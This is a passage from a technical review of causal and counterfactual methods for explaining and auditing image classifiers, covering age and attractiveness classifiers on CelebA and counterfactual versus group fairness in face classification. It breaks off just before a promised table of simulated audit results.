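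The simulator provides a fairly clear explanation for Contrastive CRL's performance. The method's theory and code assume that the same inputs always produce the same image, but the real light source flickers and the camera adds noise. The noise also varies in strength with the polariser angles, so it does not fit the simplest extension of the theory, in which noise is just added to the image. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method has to detect small shifts between datasets and that noise makes these too hard to find.

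Noise cannot explain the other two failures, since they also occurred without it. Gamella and colleagues reproduced the methods' original artificial experiments, searched widely for better settings and consulted the developers of Contrastive CRL and the multiview method. They still could not rule out that a different network design or more data would have helped. For the multiview method, they suspect that the polariser angles leave traces in the image that are hard to learn unless the model is trained with the correct answers, but they present this as a guess made after seeing the results.

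Gamella and colleagues revised the paper after discussions with Locatello and colleagues. They clarified why different inputs always give different images and corrected a statement about the score used for the multiview method. The revised version still reports that all three methods failed. They conclude that theory is no longer the only obstacle, and that turning it into reliable software deserves as much effort as the theory itself. They made the data public so that others can try new methods on the same images, but caution that a method that succeeds in the tunnel could still fail on a more complicated system.

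## Explaining why a classifier calls a face young

The methods in the light tunnel had no labels to work from and failed to find the factors behind an image. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs, each labelled yes or no for 40 attributes, including youth, grey hair and glasses. Bjøru and colleagues explain an age classifier in terms of some of these attributes. A typical explanation has the form "the classifier would have output 'old' with probability p if this person had had grey hair". To find p, they alter the photograph and run the classifier on the result.

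### From concepts to a changed photograph

The classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and it is right more than 80% of the time. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it could explain any other classifier, including an inaccurate one. Bjøru and colleagues chose as concepts the labels that correlate most strongly with age: grey hair, glasses, makeup and gender. "Young" is also a concept, and it stands for the label in the dataset, which can differ from the classifier's output.

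To build the causal graph, the researchers used a program to find pairs of concepts that depend on each other in CelebA, and a language model to choose which concept in each pair was the cause. Age and gender correlate in CelebA, but the researchers considered the correlation spurious, so they made the two independent in the graph. In the final version, being old makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and gender affects grey hair and makeup.

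The decoder is StarGAN, a 2018 image generator that alters a photograph to match a given list of attributes. In the formula x = α(z, w), w should hold whatever the concepts z leave out, but Bjøru and colleagues used the whole original photograph as w.

### The probability of sufficiency

The probability of sufficiency comes from Pearl. For a cause X and an outcome Y that are both absent, it is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome:

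PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Y₁ is the value that Y would have had under do(X = 1). For the age classifier, the outcome is a change of output from "young" to "old". If the changed concept affects others, the calculation runs over every combination k that those others could take:

PS = sum over k of P(k) × 1[h(α(k, w)) = "old"]

P(k) is the counterfactual probability of the combination for this person, and the last factor is 1 if the classifier outputs "old" for the corresponding picture and 0 otherwise.

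One photograph shows a young woman with neither grey hair nor glasses. To find out whether her hair would be grey under do(Young = 0), we need the equation for grey hair. Its noise term assigns each person to a type, which determines whether they are grey at each age. Two genders and two age groups allow 16 types. Bjøru and colleagues kept five, excluding, for example, people who are grey when young but not when old, and took the share of each type from CelebA.

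| Type | Share |
|---|---|
| Never grey | 77.4% |
| Grey if old and male | 15.1% |
| Grey if old | 7.1% |
| Grey if old or male | 0.3% |
| Always grey | 0.1% |

The woman is young and does not have grey hair, so abduction rules out only the last type. Of the remaining 99.9%, the third and fourth types would give her grey hair if she were old, with a combined probability of 7.4%. The same steps give 22.3% for a young man without grey hair. The published result for this woman implies a probability of about 5% for glasses. StarGAN then generates four versions of her as an old woman.

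| Grey hair | Glasses | Probability | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.879 | young |
| yes | no | 0.070 | old |
| no | yes | 0.047 | old |
| yes | yes | 0.004 | old |

The last three rows add up to a probability of sufficiency of 0.121, so the classifier would probably still have called this woman young if she had been old. If the concepts did not affect each other, only the first picture would count and the probability would be 0. Bjøru and colleagues treat the output for that picture as a mistake by the classifier. For a man and another woman, the probability of sufficiency was 1. Glasses alone changed the output for neither of them, and grey hair alone changed it only for the man.

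### Intervals when the equations are unknown

The five types are a modelling choice. Without that choice, the graph and the data still limit the answer to an interval. Bjøru and colleagues compute this interval by allowing all 16 types and every possible equation for the other concepts. For the woman, it is 0.121 to 0.138. If getting older never takes away grey hair or glasses, the answer is the lower end. A purely interventional calculation, which ignores her present hair and glasses and draws new ones at random for an old woman, gives 0.137.

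The interval is narrow here, but Bjøru and colleagues warn that it can run from 0 to 1 when the observed combination of attributes is rare, and rare cases are often the ones an auditor most wants to understand. Two causal models could then fit the data equally well but give opposite explanations of the same output, each with complete certainty.

Even a narrow interval holds only for the frequencies in CelebA, where grey hair is unusual. Bjøru and colleagues mention that a modeller could adjust these frequencies to match the general population. If half of the women like this one would have grey hair when old, the probability of sufficiency would be about 0.53 instead of 0.121, with the same classifier and the same four pictures.

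### What changes the output across many faces

For a global explanation, Bjøru and colleagues average the probability over all test photographs to which a change applies. The table covers people the classifier labelled young.

| Change | Probability that the output becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Young → old | 0.972 |
| Add grey hair | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

Grey hair was sufficient much more often for men (0.580) than for women (0.181). It also seemed to matter more for people with glasses, but only 43 men and 15 women wore them.

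A comparison with TCAV, a widely used method for scoring concepts, used a second classifier trained to predict CelebA's "attractive" label. TCAV finds a direction in the network's activations that separates images with a concept from images without it. Its score is the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the output for the class. The table shows both methods' scores for people the classifier labelled not attractive.

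| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Add pointy nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Add stubble | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.256 | 0.251 |

The two methods disagree most about arched eyebrows. Part of the difference comes from how they define an effect, since a step can raise nearly every image's score without moving many images across the threshold. But this cannot easily explain why removing arched eyebrows made 21% of the men "attractive" when TCAV found almost no benefit. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV's direction also picks up attributes that go with arched eyebrows in the data, whereas StarGAN changes only the eyebrows. This is plausible if StarGAN's edits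 are in fact that specific.

In the graph for this classifier, makeup affects whether a nose looks pointy and eyebrows look arched. Adding makeup to young women was sufficient with probability 0.410 when these effects were included, and 0.353 when only the makeup changed. The first probability ranges from 0.401 to 0.442 across all sets of equations that fit the graph and the data, so treating the concepts as independent underestimates it in every case.

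Bjøru and colleagues also ran Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of a photograph that contributed most to the output. It highlighted the chin of one person and the eyes of another. Such a heat map does not show what about the chin mattered, or what the output would have been if the chin had looked different.

### The graph, the generator or the classifier?

The main objection to this approach is that it uses one opaque model to explain another. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that a generated image makes it hard to separate the classifier's behaviour from what the generator has learned about how images look. When the classifier outputs "young" for the supposedly old woman, it may not be responding to her wrinkles, or StarGAN may have generated too few of them. A causal graph adds another possible source of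 error.

The graph mostly made little difference to these results. It assumes that grey hair and glasses affect no other concept, and their scores depend on it only through that assumption. For the change from young to old, treating the concepts as independent lowers the score from 0.972 to 0.966. The graph was decisive only for individuals such as the woman above. Some arrows in the graphs are also doubtful. In the graph for attractiveness, gender is a cause of smiling, which could reflect social expectations or just how the photographs were selected.

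The generator is the larger problem, and Bjøru and colleagues describe several of its weaknesses:

- The framework requires w to be independent of the concepts. The original photograph, which they use as w, contains the person's actual age and hair colour. They assume that StarGAN overwrites all of this, and checked only by looking at samples.
- StarGAN knows two ages. When it adds glasses to someone who is close to old, it also redraws them as a typical young person, and this unintended change can alter the output.
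- The pictures with grey hair are of poor quality, probably because CelebA has few examples. This could have affected the figure of 0.318.
- The classifier and StarGAN learned from the same photographs. If two attributes usually occur together in CelebA and only one is in the vocabulary, StarGAN may change both under a single name. The explanation could then hide a bias that it ought to reveal.

Oddly, adding stubble to photographs of women the classifier labels "not attractive" changes the label to "attractive" in 14% of cases. This score is hard to interpret because the classifier may respond to something strange, or StarGAN may smooth the skin whenever it redraws a face. A simple control would be to redraw every photograph with its attributes unchanged and count how often the classifier's output still changes. This is the composition test from the work on brain scans, but it measures changes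 in the classifier's output instead of pixel distance.

In one of the earliest proposals of this kind, *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) found that the face editors of the time could not reliably draw combinations that were rare in the data, such as a woman with a moustache. Because training had penalised unrealistic images, an editor might leave out the moustache or make the face less feminine. Causal explanations need these rare combinations because interventions often produce them.

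Parafita and Vitrià therefore tested their method without a generator. They used a dataset of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that contains every combination of six factors, such as floor colour and object shape, so they could look up the counterfactual image instead of generating it. They invented the causal graph themselves and sampled the scenes so that floor and wall colour were correlated without either causing the other. In one scene that the classifier had got wrong, changing the floor colour was the only single change that corrected the output. Neither a faulty image nor a wrong arrow in the graph could have produced this result, but no such dataset exists for faces.

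Kelly and colleagues remove the generator in a different way, for brain scans and photographs of skin. For each scan that the classifier labels as showing a tumour, they mask parts of the image to find a smallest set of pixels that is enough on its own to produce that label. For a scan labelled healthy, they pick the most similar tumour scan and gradually shift the pixels in a small patch of the healthy scan towards the values in that tumour scan's set, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the label changes. They tested this on 560 brain images and 277 skin images, and report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those produced by generative methods.

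The altered patch need not look like a tumour, because Kelly and colleagues want the auditor to see when a medically meaningless change is enough for the classifier to report disease. Their method finds a contrastive explanation in pixels and has the advantage of using no learned model other than the classifier. However, it cannot answer a question about age, because no patch of pixels corresponds to being older.

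### Removing objects without a graph

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, also do without a causal graph, and without a fixed list of concepts. A multimodal language model looks at the image and proposes concepts. A second model finds the region that each one occupies, and a third erases the region and fills it in to match the surroundings. The concept's score is the fall in the classifier's confidence in its original output:

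s = f(x) − f(x without the concept)

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with an earlier method, CE-FAM, on 15,380 images by erasing the regions each method identified. For a ResNet-50, erasing a concept's region reduced confidence by an average of 47% with OCCAM and 44% with CE-FAM. Erasing the most influential concept in each image reduced it by 94% and 84%, respectively. OCCAM also found usable regions in 99.6% of the images, compared with 82% for CE-FAM, which needs access to the classifier's internals.

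OCCAM still depends on a generator to fill the hole left by a removed concept. Russo and colleagues found that the edited images as a group were statistically very close to the originals (an FID of 0.76), and concluded that removing the concepts caused the drops in confidence. The FID doesn't justify that conclusion, because it compares whole collections of images and could miss a flaw that affects the classifier in a particular picture. Erasing a random region of the same size would be a more direct control.

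A large drop in confidence can also be uninformative. In one example, the concepts that mattered most for recognising a macaw included "macaw" and "parrot", while the beak and eyes mattered little. Erasing the whole bird naturally lowers the classifier's confidence that the picture shows one. Because OCCAM can only erase parts of an image, it could test whether glasses matter to an age classifier, but it could not make a person older. In photographs of volleyball, "youth" was among the most influential concepts for one model, but OCCAM could not erase youth without erasing the young person.

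### Causal factors without causal structure

O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, need neither labels nor a graph. They train a generator g with two groups of independent latent factors. The factors α should influence the classifier's output Y strongly, while the factors β account for the rest of the image. Training maximises

I(α; Y) + λ × D

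where D measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones and λ sets its weight. I(α; Y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about Y. Mutual information normally measures association. A causal measure, information flow, instead asks how the distribution of Y changes when someone sets α. The two coincide here because nothing in the model influences α, so setting it and observing it have the same consequences.

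The explanation for a classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s used one factor in α and seven in β. Changing the α factor opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, while the β factors shown changed features such as slant and thickness without changing the classifier's output. For a clothing classifier, replacing a factor in α with a random value clearly reduced accuracy, but replacing one in β had almost no effect.

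O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on their modelling decisions. It is justified for the chain from latent factor to image to output, since changing α in the generator changes what the classifier outputs, but it does not extend to the people or objects in the pictures. For a linear classifier and a round cloud of data, they prove that α lines up with the direction in which the classifier's score rises fastest. In the portrait example, where the score was 2.6A + 2U, that direction is about 0.79A + 0.61U, a mixture of age and the noise in hair colour. Moving along it would reliably turn "young" into "old", but a user could not tell whether age or hair was responsible. It is therefore fair to call the factor's effect on the classifier causal, but not the factor itself. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues leave the problem of learning factors that have causal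 links among themselves for later work.

### The nearest change that obeys the graph

DeepBC, the backtracking method of Kladny and colleagues, relies on a graph more heavily than any of these. It finds the nearest backtracking counterfactual by solving this problem:

minimise the sum of dᵢ(uᵢ′, uᵢ) subject to F_S(u′) = x_S*

Here u is the actual noise, u′ is the new noise, and dᵢ is a distance for each noise term. F turns noise into attributes and image, S marks the variables in the supposition, and x_S* gives their new values. The program replaces F with a linear approximation, solves the simpler problem exactly, and repeats from the new point, usually for about five rounds. A sparse version solves again, changing only the few noise terms that moved most.

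Kladny and colleagues used a graph for CelebA in which age and gender affect beards and baldness. They asked what would have been different if an elderly woman had had a beard. Sparse DeepBC kept her age but changed her gender, which increased her baldness. A method without the causal equations also changed her gender but didn't change her baldness. To remove a man's beard, DeepBC changed little except the noise term for beards, since many men are clean-shaven, whereas the non-causal method had to change his gender.

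These questions are about people rather than a classifier. To explain an age classifier, one would add its output as another variable at the end of the graph. Even this experiment, though, relies on classifiers for its attribute values. The search needs continuous values, so Kladny and colleagues replaced CelebA's yes-or-no labels with scores from classifiers trained to detect each attribute. "Beard" in their model therefore means the output of a beard detector.

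They compared the methods on 500 random questions. Lower is better in every column, and the first two columns use absolute differences.

| Method | Change in attributes | Change in noise | Implausibility of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, on attributes | 0.879 | 1.080 | 0.984 |
| Contrastive, on latent codes | 0.720 | 0.887 | 0.153 |
| Interventional | 0.345 | 0.314 | 0.374 |
| DeepBC, wrong graph | 0.545 | 0.400 | 0.311 |
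| DeepBC | 0.451 | 0.310 | 0.301 |

DeepBC, which minimises the change in noise, had the smallest change, but its lead over the interventional method was negligible. The noise values come from equations that Kladny and colleagues had fitted to their assumed graph, so they cannot be used to check whether that graph is right. A search through ordinary latent codes, which uses no graph, produced the most plausible combinations of attributes. Kladny and colleagues note that the quality of a counterfactual depends on its purpose.

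### Whether the explanations help anyone

Bjøru and colleagues argue that people will understand their explanations because these use familiar concepts and describe causes. No published user study appears to have tested this for explanations that combine a causal graph with an image generator. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that only a handful of papers had tested counterfactual explanations of any kind with users on image data, although researchers had designed many methods specifically for images.

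The closest evidence comes from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022). They generated artificial images, controlling how strongly each attribute was linked to the classifier's output, and asked 240 participants to identify the attributes that mattered. Participants in the baseline group, who saw only a range of images with the classifier's outputs, did better than those given concept-based explanations. Counterfactual images from an invertible network were about as useful as the baseline overall, and more useful for some attributes. None of these explanations used a causal graph, so the study doesn't show whether one would help, but it gives little reason to assume that familiar terms are enough to make an explanation useful.

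Russo and colleagues asked 30 people, recruited online, to rate written reports based on OCCAM's results. The average ratings were between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5, though the researchers do not consider this a formal user study. Judging whether a report fits a set of images is also easier than working out what the model relied on, which was the task Sixt and colleagues set.

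## Auditing face classifiers for unequal treatment

Finding out which attributes change a classifier's output is only part of an audit. The auditor also has to decide which of those changes are unfair. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test for individuals: a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute, such as race or sex, been different. For someone with protected attribute a and other features x, counterfactual fairness requires

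P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′. Ŷ_{A←a′} is the prediction under do(A = a′). Both sides are conditional on the person's actual features, so the noise terms stay those of this person.

### Changing the attribute alone

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, use an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, I. Nationality, N, is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and it affects income:

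I := 0.5 + 0.2N + U

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his U is 0.2. As an immigrant, he would have had an income of 0.7. Suppose the authority investigates everyone with an income below 0.8. If an auditor changes Bob's nationality but leaves his income at 0.9, the rule seems fair, because it doesn't use nationality. If the auditor also changes his income to 0.7, the auditor finds that the authority would have investigated Bob as an immigrant.

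A rule that uses nationality can be fair. If the authority investigates everyone for whom I − 0.2N is below 0.8, the decision depends only on U, which nationality does not affect.

| Investigate if | Bob as he is | N changed, income kept | N changed, income follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| I < 0.8 | 0.9, no | 0.9, no | 0.7, yes |
| I − 0.2N < 0.8 | 0.7, yes | 0.9, no | 0.7, yes |

Changing the attribute alone leads to the wrong conclusion about both rules. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurance example, in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race to the prediction removes the overcharge.

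Their general method is to predict only from variables that the protected attribute does not affect, including estimated noise terms. They tested it on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from residuals like those CEILS uses. The typical error was 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every variable and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. In data simulated from a fitted causal model, the predictions of both other models changed with race.

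### An attractiveness classifier

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) used a causal model to edit faces for an audit, which earlier audits had done without one. Their generator, a 2020 GAN, is long out of date, and they called the work an early prototype unsuitable for deployment, but it shows all the steps of such an audit.

Their method, ImageCFGen, follows the same steps as the brain-scan generators. With an encoder E, a generator G and new attributes a_c from the causal model, the counterfactual of a photograph x with attributes a is

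x_c = G(E(x, a), a_c)

During training, a third network receives an image, a latent code and a list of attributes, and predicts whether the encoder produced the code from a real image or the generator produced the image from a random code. The encoder and generator learn to make the two cases indistinguishable. Dash and colleagues then trained the encoder further to improve its reconstructions.

They compared each counterfactual with the redrawn original, x_r = G(E(x, a), a), instead of the photograph, because the reconstructions were still imperfect. Any effect of redrawing on the classifier's output should therefore apply to both images.

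The classifier predicted CelebA's "attractive" label with an accuracy of 82.6%. Dash and colleagues changed hair colour, pale skin and bangs, which they assumed have no effect on one another. They did not change sex, because they thought social perceptions of gender too inconsistent for a causal graph. Their measure of bias is

bias = share changed to "attractive" − share changed to "not attractive"

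Both are shares of all the people tested. A change occurs when the classifier gives the counterfactual a different output from the redrawn original. The bias is 1 if every output changes to "attractive", −1 if every output changes the other way, and 0 if the changes balance. They sampled 10,000 test photographs, left out those that already had the attribute, and treated values above 0.05 as significant.

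| Change | Outputs that changed | Of these, to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
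| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Changing hair colour alone altered about as many outputs as mirroring or brightening the image, and the outputs shifted in both directions. Adding pale skin made them shift mostly in one direction. For blond hair with pale skin, the paper's text gives the opposite direction from its table, so that result is less certain than the others.

Dash and colleagues offer a proof that zero bias implies counterfactual fairness, but it only shows that the two sets of images get the same share of "attractive" outputs. Brightening changed the output for almost a fifth of the people, yet its bias was practically zero because the changes cancelled out. Kusner and colleagues had warned that a criterion based on averages allows a model to discriminate strongly against half the people and in favour of the other half.

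The effects of one attribute on another mattered only in a supplementary test of age, where the causal graph has arrows from age to grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline. Changing young faces to old gave a bias of −0.136, and changing old faces to young gave 0.087.

To reduce the bias, Dash and colleagues trained the classifier further with a penalty:

loss = error on the true label + λ × (score for x_r − score for x_c)²

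The penalty is zero when the classifier gives a face and its counterfactual the same score. With λ = 1, the bias for pale skin combined with black hair fell from 0.159 to 0.032. It fell from 0.154 to 0.012 with brown hair and from 0.077 to −0.041 with blond hair. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, to 82.3%. But ImageCFGen generated the images for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned to ignore only this generator's version of pale skin, not skin colour in real photographs.

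### Fair to individuals but not to groups

Group fairness concerns rates across groups rather than what would have happened to one person. For example, equalised odds requires that, among people with the same true label, a classifier gives each output equally often in every group. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, posted July 2026) tested whether making a face classifier counterfactually fair also achieves group fairness.

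They started from real photographs in CelebA and LFW, another collection of faces. They used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits images from written instructions, to make women look like men and men look like women. Five annotators then judged each edit by a list of visible traits, including facial hair, jawline, hairline and makeup. The editing model tended to remove makeup. An edit needed approval from at least three annotators, and only 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs passed. In CelebA, 80% of the edits of men failed, compared with 57% of the edits of women, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs started from a photograph of a woman.

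Five other annotators checked the remaining pairs. Sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% and 93.8%, respectively.

The list of traits, rather than a causal model, determined the effects of changing sex. Hair length is not on the list, so an edit that turns a woman into a man but keeps her long hair counts as correct.

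Jung and colleagues trained classifiers to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. The table shows the share of pairs in which changing sex changed the output, and the equalised odds gap, which is the larger of the differences between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate, in percentage points. Each cell gives CelebA first and LFW second.

| Training method | Output changed with sex | Equalised-odds gap | Accuracy |
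|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% / 18.1% | 47.1 / 7.7 | 95.5% / 90.9% |
| Edited images added | 4.7% / 12.2% | 44.7 / 7.9 | 95.4% / 90.3% |
| Pairing penalty | 2.5% / 9.2% | 51.0 / 8.7 | 94.1% / 89.8% |
| MFD, a group-fairness method | 4.6% / 16.1% | 19.0 / 2.2 | 94.4% / 90.5% |
| CKD, the proposed remedy | 4.4% / 7.9% | 13.2 / 1.9 | 93.1% / 89.3% |

The pairing penalty, which works like the one Dash and colleagues used, made the output depend much less on sex but did not narrow the gap between the groups. Jung and colleagues describe the gap as worse, although the increase on CelebA is smaller than the variation between training runs of the ordinary classifier. The numbers of pairs are also small, since 10.3% of 230 is about 24 faces and 2.5% is about six.

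They explain the result by a factor G that is correlated with sex but not caused by it, and suggest hair length as an example. Their theorem concerns a counterfactually fair classifier. Among people with the same true label, the difference between women and men in how often they get a given output is at most

sum over x_Y of P(x_Y | Y = y) × max |P(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | x_Y, x_G′)|

where x_Y is the part of the image that shows the true label, and x_G and x_G′ are two versions of the part that shows G. In words, the gap cannot exceed the classifier's sensitivity to hair length.

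Suppose that, among people without blond hair, 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair. A classifier wrongly outputs "blond" for half of the long-haired people and a tenth of the short-haired ones, whatever their sex. Changing someone's sex but not their hair length therefore never changes the error rate. But the classifier makes the mistake for 42% of the women and 14% of the men, a gap of 28 points. The theorem's limit is 40 points, the difference between the 50% and 10% error rates. The theorem shows that a large gap is possible, but not that one must occur.

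To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. This changed the ordinary classifier's output in 15.3% of cases, compared with 20.4% for the classifier with the pairing penalty. By discouraging the use of sex, the penalty had apparently made the classifier rely more on hair length. In another test, they added two kinds of distortion to ordinary pictures, one standing for sex and the other for hair length. The pairing penalty kept the output stable when they changed the distortion for sex, but the gap between groups grew as the two distortions became more strongly correlated.

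Jung and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD), first trains an ordinary classifier as a teacher. For each face and its edited version, CKD then averages the teacher's two internal representations and trains a second classifier to reproduce that average for both images. The average doesn't favour either sex, and the ordinary teacher relies less on hair length than a classifier trained with the pairing penalty. When they used the penalised classifier as the teacher instead, the CelebA gap was 34.5 points.

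CKD had the smallest group gaps in the comparison and changed its output in 10.9% of the hair-length tests, but it lowered accuracy by about two points. On the edited CelebA faces, it was far more accurate than the ordinary classifier but had a larger gap (21.9 points versus 15.9), so its advantage there is less clear. All five group-fairness methods that Jung and colleagues tried on CelebA reduced the counterfactual measure. Their claim that such methods hardly affect it is true of LFW only.

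### When the two kinds of fairness agree

Anthis and Veitch (2023) prove in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that the group fairness criterion a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies depends on why the protected attribute and the label are linked in the data. A counterfactually fair predictor uses only information that the protected attribute does not affect. If nothing else links this information to the attribute, the predictions satisfy demographic parity, which means that every group gets positive predictions at the same rate. If the only link runs through the label, the predictions satisfy equalised odds, which means that they are independent of the attribute among people with the same label. A third criterion, calibration, requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of a positive label in every group.

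| Source of the bias | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it | demographic parity |
| Selection by label | Sick people and wealthier people are more likely to have the lab test that puts them in the data | equalised odds |
| Selection by predictors | A bank has data only on people who came to it because of their finances and a protected attribute | calibration |

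In each of these cases, a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it meets the matching criterion. The proof assumes that the attribute and the true outcome do not affect each other and that the attribute shares no causes with the other variables. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that no causal effects cancel out exactly.

Anthis and Veitch created the three kinds of bias in census data with a simulated protected attribute. For each kind, their counterfactually fair predictor missed the matching fairness criterion by at most 0.004 and the other criteria by 0.08 to 0.82. When the bias was measurement error, this predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% compared with 82.8%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (82.0% compared with 80.3%). A fair predictor can therefore look less accurate just because its test data are biased.

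Hair length links sex to the image by a path that bypasses the label, so the conditions for equalised odds are not met. Jung and colleagues' finding is consistent with this theorem, although they present it as contrary to earlier work on tabular data.

The opposite inference, from group fairness to counterfactual fairness, is riskier. Rosenblatt and Witter argued in 2023 that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies with a counterexample. Suppose a predictor measures how far each person's exam score is above or below the average of their own group:

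Ŷ = (X − group mean) / group standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, the predictions have the same distribution in each, so demographic parity holds. But each person has two possible scores, one for each group they could have belonged to. If the correlation between the two is ρ, someone one standard deviation above their own group's mean would on average have been ρ standard deviations above the other group's mean. Their prediction would have stayed the same only if ρ = 1. No experiment can reveal ρ, because nobody can observe both scores for the same person.

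The faithfulness assumption rules out this counterexample, because the predictor in it uses group membership to exactly cancel the group's effect on the score. But enforcing demographic parity often creates such a cancellation, so the assumption is least safe when an engineer enforces a group criterion to achieve counterfactual fairness.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove a narrower equivalence between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity among students of the same ability. They assume that this ability is latent, independent of the student's group, and recoverable from the student's records. Their method ranks each student's predicted grade among students of the same group and ability, then averages the predictions at that rank across groups. The counterfactual keeps only the student's ability and redraws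 all other noise, so it does not preserve a particular student's bad luck with homework.

### Can an intervention change someone's race?

All these definitions assume that "had this person been of another race" has a clear meaning. Anthis and Veitch ask what it would mean for a Black defendant whom a court has classified as high-risk to have been white. He might have had white parents, or his parents might have had white parents. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or somewhere else. Each version gives him a different education, job history and police record. Anthis and Veitch leave the problem open.

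Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that counterfactual fairness implicitly assumes that a person's other features stay the same when race changes. In the formal definition, features that race affects do change, and only what race does not affect, including the noise terms, stays fixed. But someone still has to say which facts about the person would have been the same if their race had been different.

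Kusner and colleagues accept that race and sex are complex constructs but consider it counterproductive to deny that they can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if making them all at once is not. For example, researchers can randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives. Silva adds that even if a concept has many parts, some aspects of it could still be causes.

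This reply works better for face classifiers than for courts. A classifier receives only a photograph, so editing the visible signs of sex or skin colour is a fairly well-defined intervention on its input, much like changing the name on an application. Such edits show only how the classifier responds to appearance, and do not cover disadvantages that a person's race or sex caused earlier in life.

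### Which effects count as unfair

Even when the intervention is clear, the auditor must decide which other attributes should change with it. In the hair example, the classifier was counterfactually fair because hair length stayed fixed when sex changed. But women more often have long hair partly because of social convention, so an auditor could reasonably treat hair length as an effect of sex. If a long-haired woman would have had short hair as a man, her chance of being wrongly labelled blond would have fallen from 50% to 10%, and the same classifier would be unfair.

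In path-specific fairness, the auditor makes this choice explicit by marking some causal paths from the protected attribute as unfair and others as acceptable. The attribute takes its new value along the unfair paths and keeps its old value along the others. For the hair classifier, the auditor could let the change in sex alter only the jawline, or both the jawline and hair length. Kusner and colleagues note that this approach requires further assumptions about how a person's different counterfactual outcomes are related, and that even then the data may not determine the answer.

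No dataset can show which causal paths are unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal models help by making explicit the assumptions behind intuitive notions of fairness. Silva likewise says that people have to choose the protected attributes themselves rather than leave the choice to an automated procedure.

Some unfair effects are also real risks. Silva describes a business owner whose business is more likely to fail because local customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic background. A loan that ignores this risk could leave the owner in debt. Silva suggests screening out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, ranking the remaining applicants by a counterfactually fair score, and using public or charitable funds to share the losses, since a classifier alone cannot change who bears them.

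### When the causal graph is uncertain

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs, and an audit normally assumes one of them. Valério and colleagues, in work posted in January 2026, instead repeat the audit over many plausible graphs:

1. The auditor states what is known, for example that nothing in the data can cause a person's race.
2. A program resamples the training data many times and searches each sample for graphs that fit it and respect these restrictions.
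3. For each graph, the program fits causal equations and computes a counterfactual for every person in the test set.
4. The auditor reports how often the classifier's output changes, on average and over the middle 95% of the graphs.

The first test used 1,000 simulated cases with a protected attribute A and two other features, X₁ and X₂. The figures below are for a logistic regression. They show the share of people with a negative output who would have got a positive one if A had changed from 0 to 1.

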